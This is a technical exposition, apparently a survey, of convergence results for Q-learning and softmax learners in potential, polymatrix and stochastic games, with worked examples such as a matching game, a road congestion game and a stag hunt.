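In the matching game, both players choose A with the same probability at any quantal response equilibrium. If Row chose A more often than Column, Column would gain more from playing A than Row would. Column's softmax reply would then put more weight on A than Row's, contradicting the assumption.

Let m be the probability of A minus the probability of B. Each player's payoff gap between A and B is then also m, and the softmax formula gives

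m = tanh(m / (2τ)).

One solution is m = 0, where both players choose A and B with equal probability. The right-hand side has slope 1/(2τ) at m = 0 and flattens out on either side, so it equals m elsewhere only if that slope exceeds 1. The equal-probability solution is therefore the only equilibrium when the temperature τ is 0.5 or higher, but below 0.5 there are two more, one favouring A and the other B.

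| Temperature | Probability of the favoured action | Rounds in which the players match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.763 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.855 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 99.99% |

When τ is below 0.5, coin-flipping is still an equilibrium, but it is a saddle point of F. At τ = 0.2, F is 0.78 at the coin-flipping equilibrium and 1.00 at the other two. Moving away from coin-flipping raises F if both players lean towards the same action and lowers it if they lean towards different ones. If Row's estimates start out favouring A by 0.1 and Column's start out favouring B by 0.1, they converge to the saddle point under the limiting equation.

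Actual learners also have noise, which pushes them off it. Leslie and Collins quote a theorem by Pemantle that rules out convergence to such an unstable point if the noise acts in every direction and the steps shrink like 1/nʳ, where 1/2 < r ≤ 1. The payoff gaps of individual Q-learners in the matching game meet these conditions, so at τ = 0.2 the learners converge with probability one to one of the two equilibria where they match 99% of the time.

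Escape can take a very long time near the critical temperature. A small common leaning towards one action grows at the rate 1/(2τ) − 1. With steps of 1/n, the learners at τ = 0.2 double their leaning each time the number of rounds grows by about 60%. At τ = 0.45, the number of rounds must grow by a factor of 512 for each doubling. A simulation at that temperature could show coin-flipping for millions of rounds, even though the learners will eventually stop.

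### From two players to many

Leonardos and Piliouras's theorem concerns the differential equation, in which players respond to exact expected payoffs. A theorem about learners must also handle the randomness of single rounds. The standard method, stochastic approximation, writes each update as the step size multiplied by the sum of an expected change and a noise term with mean zero. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total noise over any fixed length of time in the equation tends to zero as learning continues, so the learners' path looks more and more like a solution of the equation.

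Leslie and Collins applied this method to two-player games. The proof in Leslie's thesis goes through a second equation,

dy/dt = softmax(r(y)/τ) − y,

in which each strategy y moves towards the softmax reply to the others. In a two-player game, a player's expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. If y follows this second equation, the payoffs r(y) therefore follow the Q-learning equation. Leslie then shows that estimates with any other starting values end up behaving like payoffs against some strategy of the opponent. Convergence of the second equation, which other researchers had already established for two-player zero-sum games, thus carries over to the estimates. He notes that two-player partnership games need only a little extra work if their quantal response equilibria are finite or countable in number.

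With three players, a payoff can depend on the product of two opponents' probabilities. It is then not jointly linear in their strategies, and the link between the two equations no longer holds.

Donmez and Sayin prove that individual Q-learning converges almost surely to quantal response equilibrium in polymatrix games that are zero-sum or have an exact potential, with any number of players. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. Specifically, weighted averages of past actions converge to the equilibrium, and the Q-value estimates approach the expected payoffs against those averages. The result also holds if some players observe some of the others and form beliefs about them, which made convergence faster in their simulations.

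The road game is a polymatrix game, because each other driver on the same road adds 1 to a driver's delay. Any congestion game whose delays grow linearly with the number of users is also a polymatrix game. The three-player game of Rowena, Colin and Matt is not a polymatrix game, because Rowena's gain from playing Up instead of Down is not a sum of separate contributions from Colin and Matt. Her gain is 4 if they both play Left, −1 if they both play Right, and 0 otherwise.

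### Is the many-player case open?

Papers disagree about potential games with more than two players. Arslan and Yüksel called this case unresolved, and the survey *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) restates the convergence result only for two players. Chasparis wrote in November 2025 that no convergence results exist for individual Q-learning in multi-player games, but this is out of date for polymatrix potential games. The remark was probably carried over from before Donmez and Sayin's theorem, since nearly the same sentence appears in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017).

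Two older results nearly cover all exact potential games, but for slightly different learners. The two-timescale algorithm of Leslie and Collins moves each strategy slowly towards the softmax reply to the player's estimates, without dividing by a probability. They prove that it converges with probability one in partnership games with any number of players. The quantity that rises in their proof is again F, the common payoff plus τ times the players' entropies. Softmax replies depend only on payoff differences, which are the same in an exact potential game as in the partnership game where everyone receives P, so the argument extends to exact potential games.

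A drawback of the separate timescales is that the noise acts on the fast estimates and becomes negligible for the slow strategies. Leslie and Collins point out that Pemantle's argument therefore no longer applies. Their theorem does not rule out that, at a low temperature, two players in the matching game end up choosing between their actions with equal probability.

The closest published result is in *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013), which proves that a softmax learner converges almost surely to a connected set of quantal response equilibria in any potential game if its payoff estimates are bounded and correct on average. This learner keeps a running score for each action and updates all of them, whereas an individual Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it just played.

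For individual Q-learning itself, the rising function F appears to supply what is missing. The following is an inference from F and standard stochastic approximation, not a published theorem. It requires that:

- the game is finite, with bounded payoffs and an exact or weighted potential;
- the players draw their actions independently by softmax choice, each at a fixed positive temperature;
- all players use the same sequence of steps, which meets the two summation conditions, and divide each step by the probability of the action played, with a cap of 1.

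The players' strategies should then converge with probability one to a connected set of quantal response equilibria, and to a single equilibrium if the equilibria are isolated. The cap keeps the estimates bounded. The strategies follow their own equation, under which F rises everywhere except at equilibria. The values of F at the equilibria must also not fill an interval, which Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth functions, guarantees. The players' steps may differ by constant factors, since each factor only multiplies that player's variance in the formula for dF/dt.

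### Traffic learners that do not divide

Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, analyse the ordinary rule, without the division. Each day, N drivers choose among parallel routes by softmax and update only the estimate for the route they took. The limiting equation keeps the probability of the action as a factor:

dq(a)/dt = x(a) × (r(a) − q(a)).

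The estimates no longer drop out of this equation, and their overall level affects how the strategies move, as it did for the over-optimistic Row player. Cominetti and colleagues report that in simulations neither the potential nor its sum with the entropy terms changes steadily in one direction at first, though both do later. They therefore could not use F to prove convergence from every starting point.

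They show instead that, at high enough temperatures, the map from current estimates to new expected payoffs is a contraction. This means that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so there is only one rest point, and the learners converge to it almost surely. For players with a common temperature, the traffic version of the condition is

τ > (N − 1)δ / 2,

where δ is the largest increase in delay that one more driver can cause on any route.

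In the road game, N = 10 and δ = 1, so the theorem requires a temperature above 4.5. At such temperatures, the rest point is for every driver to choose a road by coin flip. The drivers then split evenly on only about 25% of days, and their average delay is 5.5, compared with 5 at a pure equilibrium. The general condition, for games other than traffic games, would require a temperature above 18.

The coin-flipping equilibrium is the road game's only rest point at temperatures above 0.5. Cominetti and colleagues prove that when players are identical and the rest point is unique, learners who start near it converge to it under the limiting equation. Their simulations suggest that learners converge from any starting point, but they did not prove this.

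Below τ = 0.5, the road game also has equilibria in which five drivers favour each road, with the same probabilities as in the table for the matching game. At τ = 0.2, each driver takes the favoured road 99.3% of the time, and the drivers split evenly on 93% of days. The theorem of Cominetti and colleagues does not cover these temperatures, but Donmez and Sayin's does, because its only lower limit on τ is zero.

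### Lowering the temperature

At a fixed low temperature τ, a quantal response equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium in payoffs. Each player's strategy maximises its expected payoff plus τ times its entropy. A player with m actions gives up at most ln m of entropy by switching to its best single action, so the switch can raise its expected payoff by at most τ ln m. With two actions and τ = 0.2, this limit is 0.14, and the actual gain at the favourable equilibria of the matching game is 0.007. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) likewise shows that any quantal response equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that depends on the players' temperatures. However, a small error does not imply coordination, since players who flip coins in the matching game are at an exact Nash equilibrium.

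One could run the learners at a fixed temperature until they settle, lower the temperature, and run them again. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) describes such a procedure, but its players update every action's estimate with the exact expected payoff, so they face no sampling noise. For individual Q-learners, the fixed-temperature theorems apply to each stage separately. However, they describe only what happens as the number of rounds in a stage goes to infinity, and do not give the number of rounds after which it is safe to lower the temperature.

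The theorems above do not apply if the temperature falls continuously during a single run. Leslie and Collins define convergence at a fixed temperature. When the temperature changes, the formula for dF/dt also gains a second term, (dτ/dt) × Σᵢ H(xᵢ). This term is negative while the temperature falls, so F can decrease.

The need to explore also limits how fast the temperature can drop. With two actions and estimates between 0 and 1, softmax can give the worse action a probability as low as about exp(−1/τ). If τ = c / ln n in round n, this floor is about n^(−1/c). It guarantees that every action is tried infinitely often only if c is at least 1. With steps of 1/n, the total variance added by the divided steps is finite under this floor only if c is greater than 1. The temperature should therefore still be above 0.07 after a million rounds. Cooling slowly enough to meet both conditions does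 not prove convergence, but faster cooling can make players nearly stop exploring before they have found an equilibrium.

In his thesis, Leslie proves convergence without permanent exploration for a different learner, which stores a strategy and moves it towards an exact best reply. This learner converges to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, in non-degenerate two-player games where one player has two actions, and in games that players can solve by repeatedly removing dominated actions. The proof does not extend to partnership games. Solutions of the underlying best-reply equation do reach the set of equilibria there, but Leslie's method shows only that the learners end up in a set that solutions need not leave, and such a set may also contain points that are not equilibria.

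The final temperature also does not determine where the players end up. Take a stag-hunt game that Chasparis uses as an example.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Row plays B | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

This game has an exact potential, equal to 2 at (A, A), 3 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere. At τ = 2, its only quantal response equilibrium has both players choosing A with probability 0.35. As the temperature falls, this equilibrium moves smoothly towards (B, B). A stable equilibrium near (A, A) appears only below a temperature of about 0.73. Players who have been following the first equilibrium stay near it, and end up earning about 4 each instead of the 5 they would earn at (A, A).

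Suppose instead that the players start near (A, A) at τ = 0.5, and we raise the temperature to 1 to make them explore more. The equilibrium near (A, A) disappears, and under the limiting equation the players move to an equilibrium near (B, B), where they choose A with probability 0.06. They stay near (B, B) when the temperature returns to 0.5.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that such effects can be arbitrarily large. For any factor, there are potential games and starting points for which a period of exploration multiplies every player's eventual payoff by at least that factor, and others for which it divides every payoff by at least as much. Cooling slowly therefore does not guarantee a good equilibrium, or even the one with the highest potential, which log-linear learning favours at low temperatures.

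## Q-learning in phases of fixed policies

Softmax learners settle near an equilibrium but keep randomising. Arslan and Yüksel's decentralized Q-learning aims for a pure equilibrium instead. Players keep their policies fixed for a long phase, estimate the payoff of each of their actions, and only then consider switching. The algorithm also works in games whose state changes over time, but the proof is easiest to follow when the same game repeats.

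The proof has two parts. The first shows that players who knew their best replies would reach a pure equilibrium by a simple random process, even if they all moved at the same time. The second shows that a long phase lets players learn their best replies almost without error.

### The best-reply process with inertia

The random process comes from Peyton Young's 2004 book *Strategic Learning and Its Limits*. In each round, every player compares its current action with its best replies to the others' current actions, and all players then act at once:

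- A player whose current action is already a best reply keeps it.
- Any other player keeps its action with probability λ, the inertia, and otherwise switches to one of its best replies, picked uniformly.

Every pure equilibrium is a resting point of this process, even if it isn't strict, because no player switches from a best reply to an equally good action. In Game 3, for example, Column doesn't switch actions at (A, B), although both give it the same payoff there.

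Suppose that n players with k actions each are at some other profile, and that a path of strict best replies leads from it to an equilibrium. The first step on the shortest such path has one particular player switching to one particular best reply. That player decides to switch with probability 1 − λ, and picks the right action with probability at least 1/k. Each of the other n − 1 players stays put with probability at least λ. If all players have the same inertia, the process therefore takes exactly this step with probability at least

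p = (1 − λ) × λⁿ⁻¹ / k.

Let L again be the length of the longest of these shortest paths. The process follows a whole path with probability at least pᴸ, and if the path has fewer than L steps, the players stay at the equilibrium for the remaining rounds. So from any profile, the players are at a pure equilibrium L rounds later with probability at least pᴸ.

If the players do not reach a pure equilibrium within L rounds, they have a probability of at least pᴸ of reaching one in the next L rounds, whatever profile they are then in. The probability that they have still not reached one after m blocks of L rounds is at most (1 − pᴸ)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows. They therefore reach a pure equilibrium with probability one and stay there. The expected wait is at most 1/pᴸ blocks, or L/pᴸ rounds.

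With inertia, the players need no rule for whose turn it is to move, because there is always some chance that exactly one of them moves.

### How long the wait can be

Arslan and Yüksel needed only the fact that the chance of reaching equilibrium within L rounds is positive. Gao and colleagues proved the explicit bound, in a form that allows players to differ in their inertia and number of actions. They also turned it into a number of rounds after which the players are at equilibrium with probability at least 1 − η:

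L × ln η / ln(1 − pᴸ) + L.

The bound is usually far larger than the actual expected wait. In the road game with ten drivers, all starting on the same road, and an inertia of 1/2, L is 5 and p is 1/2,048, so the bound is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ rounds. The actual expected wait is about 5.9 rounds. The bound is based only on the chance that five particular drivers leave one after another in a set order, but any five of the ten can leave together. That happens in the first round with probability 252/1,024, or about 25%.

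In other games, the wait can actually be long. Arieli and Young, in *Stochastic Learning Dynamics and Speed of Evolution in Population Games*, study a random better-reply process in large populations and find that in weakly acyclic games, the time to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the size of the population if each player's better replies are subject to its own random shocks. In the congestion games where every path is exponentially long, L is exponential in the size of the game, and 1/pᴸ is exponential in L.

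### The algorithm

Players who see only their own payoffs can't run this process, because they can't tell which actions are best replies. In the algorithm of Arslan and Yüksel, a phase of many rounds takes the place of each round of the process. Each player has an exploration rate ε, an inertia λ and a tolerance d, all positive, and does the following:

1. It holds one baseline action for the whole phase.
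2. In each round, it plays the baseline action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly from all its actions, including the baseline.
3. After each payoff, it updates its estimate for the action it played by the usual averaging rule. The step depends on how often it has tried that action during the current phase.
4. At the end of the phase, it lists every action whose estimate is within d of its highest estimate.
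5. If the baseline action is on the list, the player keeps it. If not, the player still keeps it with probability λ, and otherwise switches to an action picked uniformly from the list.
6. It resets its trial counts, may also reset its estimates to any values within fixed bounds, and starts the next phase.

All players begin and end their phases together. Apart from this shared timetable, a player needs no information about the others.

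With a step size of 1/n on the nth trial of an action, each estimate is that action's mean payoff during the current phase. Resetting the counts makes the steps large again, so new payoffs quickly replace estimates learned against baseline policies that the other players may have since changed.

### When the lists are correct

A player's list is correct if it contains exactly the best replies to the other players' baseline actions. If every list is correct, step 5 is the best-reply process with inertia. Two kinds of error can make a list wrong.

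One is the bias from the others' exploration. All the other players stick to their baselines with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹. The average payoff of an action during the phase therefore differs from its payoff against the baselines by at most

(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹) × R,

where R is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. A low exploration rate makes this bias small, but a longer phase doesn't reduce it.

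The other error is noise, which a longer phase does reduce. No player changes its baseline or exploration rate during a phase, so each trial of an action draws a payoff from the same distribution. Each player is then a single learner facing fixed opponents, so its estimates converge. There are finitely many baseline profiles, so one phase length can be long enough for all of them. Arslan and Yüksel also show that one length works for all starting estimates within the fixed bounds.

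The tolerance d keeps small estimation errors from changing the list. Arslan and Yüksel require d to be less than g, the smallest nonzero payoff difference between two actions of the same player when the others' actions are fixed. A list is then correct if every estimate is off by less than both d/2 and (g − d)/2. Two equally good best replies have estimates less than d apart, so both are on the list. An inferior action is at least g worse, so its estimate falls more than d below the highest and the player leaves it out.

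The exploration rate must therefore be low enough to keep the bias below this limit, with room left for noise. In the game with the penalty of −30, g is 0.5, and with a tolerance of 0.25 the exploration rate must be below about 0.008. Row still ranks its actions correctly at (A, A) when the rate is below 0.063, but the proof requires a much lower rate because it must leave a margin for error at every profile.

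The limits on d and ε depend on the payoffs, which the players don't know. A designer who also doesn't know them can't be sure of meeting the theorem's conditions.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let η be the probability that at least one list is wrong during a block of L phases. Players whose baselines form an equilibrium keep them through the block with probability at least 1 − η. Players elsewhere reach an equilibrium by the end of the block with probability at least (1 − η)pᴸ. If xₘ is the probability that the baselines are at equilibrium at the start of block m, then

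xₘ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η) × [xₘ + pᴸ(1 − xₘ)].

Repeating this step drives the lower bound on xₘ towards

(1 − η)pᴸ / (η + (1 − η)pᴸ).

This number is close to 1 only if η is small compared with pᴸ, so errors must be rare compared with the players' chances of finding an equilibrium. If pᴸ is 1/16, an error probability of 0.001 guarantees a long-run probability of equilibrium of at least 98.4%, but an error probability of 0.05 guarantees only 54%.

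Arslan and Yüksel draw three conclusions, which depend on the lengths of the phases. The first applies when the phases are long but need not grow. For any target probability below 1, there is a minimum phase length that ensures that, in every phase from some point on, the baselines are at a pure equilibrium with at least that probability. The players may still leave the equilibrium occasionally. If the phases never grow, bad luck in a single phase can always produce a wrong list, and it generally will if play continues forever.

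If the phase lengths tend to infinity, however slowly, the probability that the baseline policies are at equilibrium tends to one. But the players need not settle on fixed baseline policies.

If the phases grow fast enough, the baselines settle at a single pure equilibrium with probability one. The probabilities of a wrong list then have a finite sum over all phases, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, only finitely many phases produce a wrong list. After the last such phase, the baselines follow the best-reply process with inertia, which reaches an equilibrium and never leaves it.

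Arslan and Yüksel prove that suitable phase lengths exist but give no formula. Their proof also requires more than a finite sum, since the error probability must fall faster than (1 − pᴸ)ᵐ from block to block. For repeated games with bounded payoffs, the argument in the last paragraph gives an explicit schedule, although this is an inference and not a published theorem. If the estimates are sample means, the probability of a wrong list falls exponentially with phase length, so it is enough for the kth phase to last k rounds, as long as d and ε are within their limits. The designer doesn't have to know pᴸ or exactly how fast the error probability falls.

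All three conclusions are about the baselines only, since the players never stop exploring.

### The three-player test game

The game of Rowena, Colin and Matt has two pure equilibria, ULL and DRR, and a ring of six other profiles along which players can move without changing their payoffs. The smallest nonzero payoff gap g is 1. Suppose every player uses a tolerance of 0.5, an inertia of 1/2 and an exploration rate of 0.02, which is below the limit of about 0.05 for this tolerance. Each player then plays its other action in 1% of rounds.

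If the baselines start at URL and the phase is long enough to remove nearly all the noise, the players end the phase with the following estimates.

| Player | Baseline | Estimates | Actions on the list | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowena | Up | Up 0.06, Down 0.03 | Both | Keeps Up |
| Colin | Right | Left 4.90, Right 0.98 | Left | Switches to Left with probability 1/2 |
| Matt | Left | Left 0.06, Right 0.03 | Both | Keeps Left |

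If Colin switches, the baselines become ULL. Every player then estimates about 4.90 for its baseline and 0.98 for its other action, so nobody switches again unless a list is wrong. If Colin doesn't switch, he has the same chance to switch in the next phase.

The other five profiles in the ring work the same way. In each, exactly one player can gain strictly, and its move leads directly to an equilibrium, so L is 1. The other two players are indifferent, and the tolerance keeps their baselines on their lists. The expected wait is therefore 2 phases, compared with the general bound of 16.

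The tolerance keeps exploration from causing a mistake. At DRL, Rowena earns nothing from either action against the others' baselines, but their occasional trials make Up look better by 0.03. With no tolerance, she would take Down off her list. Matt has a good reason to switch to Right, so the two could then move in the same phase and end up at URR instead of the equilibrium DRR.

### Why weak acyclicity is enough

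The proof uses the potential P only to show that every path of strict best replies ends at an equilibrium, which guarantees that L exists. P may fall when several players switch at once, but this doesn't affect the proof. The players only need a positive chance of following one such path from whatever joint policy they reach.

In any game that is weakly acyclic under best replies, every profile has a sequence of best replies that leads to a Nash equilibrium, even if other best replies can cycle, as in the three-node routing game.

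The convergence proof for softmax learners needed a potential that matched the sizes of the players' gains, because those learners respond to averages over mixed strategies. Here, exploration is low enough that each player responds to the single profile formed by the others' baselines. The proof uses only the ranking of each player's actions against that profile, so ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials are also enough.

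Arslan and Yüksel also extend the result to paths on which several players switch in the same step. They give a three-player game with six profiles from which no sequence of best replies by one player at a time reaches an equilibrium. From one of these profiles, the second and third players can switch to their best replies together, and a best reply by the first player then leads to an equilibrium. The algorithm allows such joint moves, so it also converges in this game.

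Counting moves by several players at once can also improve the waiting-time bound. The probability that s particular players make particular best replies while everyone else stays put is at least ((1 − λ)/k)ˢ × λⁿ⁻ˢ. In the road game, one joint move by at most five drivers reaches an equilibrium from any profile. With an inertia of 1/2, that move has probability at least 1/32,768, so the bound on the expected wait falls from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ rounds to 32,768.

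### Comparing the baseline with one alternative

The phase algorithm can fail in games that are weakly acyclic under better replies but not under best replies. In the game with actions H, T and X, it can't leave the cycle of best replies among the four profiles made up of H and T, because X never appears on a correct list at those profiles.

For such games, Arslan and Yüksel give a second algorithm. At the start of each phase, a player draws one alternative at random from the actions other than its baseline. At the end of the phase, it compares its estimates for only these two actions. If the estimate for the alternative is higher by at least the tolerance, the player switches to it with probability 1 − λ. Otherwise it keeps its baseline.

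At (H, T), for example, Row may draw X and switch to it, although T would have been even better. If Column then draws X and switches to it while Row keeps playing X, the players reach the equilibrium (X, X).

The proof is the same as before, with better-reply paths in place of best-reply paths. A player draws the right alternative with probability 1/(k − 1), so a given step has probability at least (1 − λ) × λⁿ⁻¹ / (k − 1). The three conclusions about phase lengths still hold, under similar limits on the tolerance and the exploration rate. In general, each player must keep two sets of estimates, one for the baseline policy and one for the alternative. In a repeated game without a state, both sets estimate the same payoffs, so one table is enough.

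Neither algorithm is sure to reach an equilibrium that no improvement path leads to, such as (X, X) after Row's payoff of 1 in the bottom row is changed to 0. *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, 2024) defines a wider class of games for learners who experiment with new strategies whenever they are not playing a best reply. In the altered game, Row is not playing a best reply at (H, T), so such a learner in Row's position might try X even though its payoff is no higher than H's. Column is then not playing a best reply either and might also try X. Once both play X, neither has a reason to experiment further.

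### Earlier payoff-based processes

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* traces the idea of fixed phases to regret testing, a method for repeated games that Foster and Young published in 2006. Arslan and Yüksel were inspired by a later paper that Arslan wrote with Marden, Young and others, *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (2009). It describes three processes for players who see only their own actions and payoffs.

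The simplest method, safe experimentation, is for games in which all players receive the same payoff and measure it without noise. Each player remembers a baseline action and the highest payoff it has received. It usually plays the baseline, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. If a round's payoff exceeds the player's previous highest, its action in that round becomes the new baseline. All players receive the same payoff, so they all update together. Once they play an action profile with the highest possible payoff, their baselines stay at that profile.

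This process finds the best equilibrium, but the proof relies on all players randomly picking the right actions in the same round. With ten players, two actions each and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed chance of this is only about 10⁻¹³ per round. Noise would also break the process, since a payoff inflated by chance could set a record that no real improvement ever beats.

Simple experimentation works in every weakly acyclic game, again if payoffs are noise-free. A player compares the payoff from an experiment with its latest baseline payoff instead of its highest payoff so far. If the experiment pays more, the player adopts the new action and payoff as its baseline. If not, it keeps the old ones. In rounds when it doesn't experiment, it updates its baseline payoff to the payoff it just received.

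A player who is not experimenting can thus record a misleading payoff because another player is. Suppose both players in the matching game have settled on A, and Row tries B once. Row gains nothing and returns to A, but Column has recorded a payoff of 0. If nobody experiments in the next round, Column records 1 again. The players can leave an equilibrium only after at least two experiments, either in the same round or so close together that the second comes before the payoffs have recovered.

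Players therefore leave an equilibrium with probability of order ε² per round, while a step along an improvement path needs only one suitable experiment, which has probability of order ε. As ε falls, the share of time they spend away from equilibrium goes to zero. Marden and colleagues count the experiments that each move between profiles requires and conclude that, for any probability below 1, the players are at a pure equilibrium with at least that probability at every sufficiently late time if ε is small enough.

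The last of the three processes, sample experimentation, allows payoffs with mean-zero noise and has most of the features of the phase algorithm. Players hold their baselines for a phase of fixed length, explore with a small probability and average the payoffs of each action. Each player lists the actions whose average payoff exceeds the baseline's by at least a tolerance. If the list is empty, the player keeps its baseline. If not, it keeps the baseline with a probability equal to its inertia and otherwise picks an action from the list at random. The list includes all better replies, so this process also escapes the cycle in the game with actions H, T and X.

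The theorem for sample experimentation corresponds to Arslan and Yüksel's first conclusion, which is for long phases that need not grow. It is stronger in one respect, because it covers the actions players actually take and not just their baselines. This requires exploration to be so rare that all players are likely to stick to their baselines in any given round. Arslan and Yüksel added convergence with probability one for growing phases and extended the results to games with changing states. The phases can be very long in practice. In a traffic simulation with 1,000 drivers and noisy payoffs, Marden and colleagues used phases of 500,000 rounds.

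### Phases that do not line up

The proof for the phase algorithm requires all players to update their baselines at the same time. If one player changes its baseline during another's phase, the other's estimates combine payoffs earned against two different profiles. Suppose Row runs a phase of 1,000 rounds in the matching game with A as its baseline, and Column switches from A to B after 900 rounds. Row's sample means are then about 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so Row keeps A even though A now yields a payoff of zero.

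Marden and colleagues argued informally that inertia makes a shared timetable unnecessary. Every player has some chance of keeping its baseline at each update, so eventually they will all keep their baselines long enough to learn accurate values. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* points out two gaps in this argument. First, the long-run share of time spent at equilibrium depends on the chance of entering an equilibrium relative to the chance of leaving it, and inertia affects both. Second, a learner whose steps shrink during a phase gives too much weight to old payoffs, so it may need a very long period of unchanged baselines to correct its estimates.

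The paper closes both gaps by keeping the inertia and using a constant step size. With the step size and exploration rate both set to 0.1, Row's estimates at the end of the same phase would be almost 0 for A and about 0.4 for B, so Row would see that B is now better.

Each player may then choose its own phase lengths, as long as they all lie between some minimum T and a fixed multiple of T. The upper limit prevents players with short phases from disrupting a slower player's learning too often. For any desired probability below 1, the baselines are at a pure equilibrium with at least that probability at every sufficiently late time, if the step sizes are small enough and T is long enough for those step sizes and that multiple. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the baselines eventually stay at an equilibrium permanently.

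## Games whose state changes with play

So far, the players have repeated the same game, but in many systems their actions also affect the situation they face later. For example, if transmissions from two wireless devices collide, both devices have longer queues in the next round.

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, has finitely many states. In each round, the players see the current state s and choose their actions a at the same time. Player i receives the payoff uᵢ(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A game with one state is an ordinary repeated game.

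A stationary policy gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy picks one action in each state. The value of a joint policy π to player i, starting from state s, is

Vᵢ(s, π) = the expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the player's payoff in round t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10. A joint policy is an equilibrium if no player can raise its value from any state by changing its own policy alone. Every finite stochastic game of this kind has an equilibrium in stationary policies, but it may not have one in deterministic policies.

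Q-learning now needs an estimate for each action in each state. After playing a in state s and moving to s′, the learner sets

Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + step × (payoff + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)).

The new term, γ max_b Q(s′, b), estimates the value of continuing from s′ if the learner plays as well as it can. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the payoff is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so a step size of 0.1 raises the estimate to 4.15.

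### Improvement paths through policies

If all the other players keep to stationary policies, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision problem, in which the current state and the player's own action determine its expected payoff and the probability of each next state. Such a problem always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Q-learning finds the true values if the player tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes meet the two summation conditions.

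In games whose state changes with play, deterministic joint policies can take the place of action profiles. Arslan and Yüksel define a strict best reply as a policy that gives a player the highest possible value from every state, and a higher value than its current policy from at least one. So a single step of an improvement path can change a player's actions in many states.

If all players receive the same payoffs and have the same discount factor, every path of strict best replies ends. Each step raises the common value of at least one state without lowering the value of any other, so the sum of the values over all states rises. This sum can't rise forever because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

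A player with k actions in each of S states has k^S deterministic policies. With two actions and ten states, each player has 1,024 policies, and three such players have about a billion joint policies. But each player's table has only 20 estimates, one for each action in each state, because a player can find a best policy by choosing the best action in each state separately.

The phase algorithm needs few changes when the game's state changes with play. Each player's baseline is now a deterministic policy, and at the end of a phase the player lists the near-best actions for each state. The player keeps its baseline if the baseline's action in every state is on that state's list. Otherwise, it may switch to a new baseline by picking a listed action at random for each state.

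The proof still relies on accurate lists and a positive chance of following a best-reply path. However, the guaranteed chance of picking a particular best reply falls from 1/k to 1/kˢ, because a player may be indifferent between its actions in every state. The bound on the waiting time can therefore be far larger than in a repeated game with the same players and actions.

Arslan and Yüksel add a reachability condition because random trials alone don't ensure that players learn about every state. For any two states, some finite sequence of joint actions must lead from the first to the second with positive probability. Players who explore have a positive chance of choosing every such sequence, so they would visit every state infinitely often if the phase never ended. A game in which a machine can break down permanently doesn't meet the condition.

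Players can still visit some reachable states only rarely. Suppose a player reaches a state only by making five particular trials in a row, each with probability 0.05. Each attempt has about a 3 in 10 million chance of succeeding, so the phases must be extremely long for the player to learn what to do there.

### Potentials for the whole game

In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ tracks each player's gains in long-run value. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, require that for every state s, every player i and all stationary policies,

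Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, π) = Φ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, π),

where πᵢ′ is the player's new policy and π₋ᵢ are the others' unchanged policies.

Each strict best reply raises the sum of Φ over all states, so every path of strict best replies through deterministic policies ends at an equilibrium. Every Markov potential game therefore has a deterministic equilibrium, and the phase algorithm applies to any such game that meets the reachability condition.

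Even if the one-shot game in each state has a potential, the whole game may not, as an example by Leonardos and colleagues shows. Their example has two players, Row and Column, and two states, 0 and 1. Row receives 2 in every round spent in state 0, and Column receives 2 in every round spent in state 1. All other payoffs are zero. Both players choose 0 or 1, and the state stays the same if their choices match and changes if they differ.

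The actions don't affect the current payoffs, so the one-shot game in each state has a constant function as an exact potential. But the players prefer different next states. Suppose play starts in state 0 with γ = 0.9. If Row's policy matches Column's action, play stays in state 0, and the values are 20 for Row and 0 for Column. Column can then change its policy to move play to state 1 and keep it there, which gives Row 2 and Column 18. Row can reply by matching Column in state 0 again, and so on. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium and can't be a Markov potential game. It does have an equilibrium in which both players choose their actions by fair coin flips in both states, with values of 11 for Row and 9 for Column.

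An exact potential can also fail to exist when players broadly agree about where to go. In another example from the paper, two players face a coordination game with an exact potential φ. They stay in it only if both choose action 0, and otherwise move permanently to a second state. If they choose action 0 with probabilities p and q, player i's value from the first state is

[φ(π) + uᵢ(π₋ᵢ)] / (1 − γpq).

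In a one-shot game, the term uᵢ(π₋ᵢ) would cancel when player i changed its own policy. Here it doesn't cancel, because player i's policy also affects the denominator, which reflects how long the players stay. Leonardos and colleagues note that this game still has an ordinal potential. It fails the reachability condition, though, because the players can never return to the first state.

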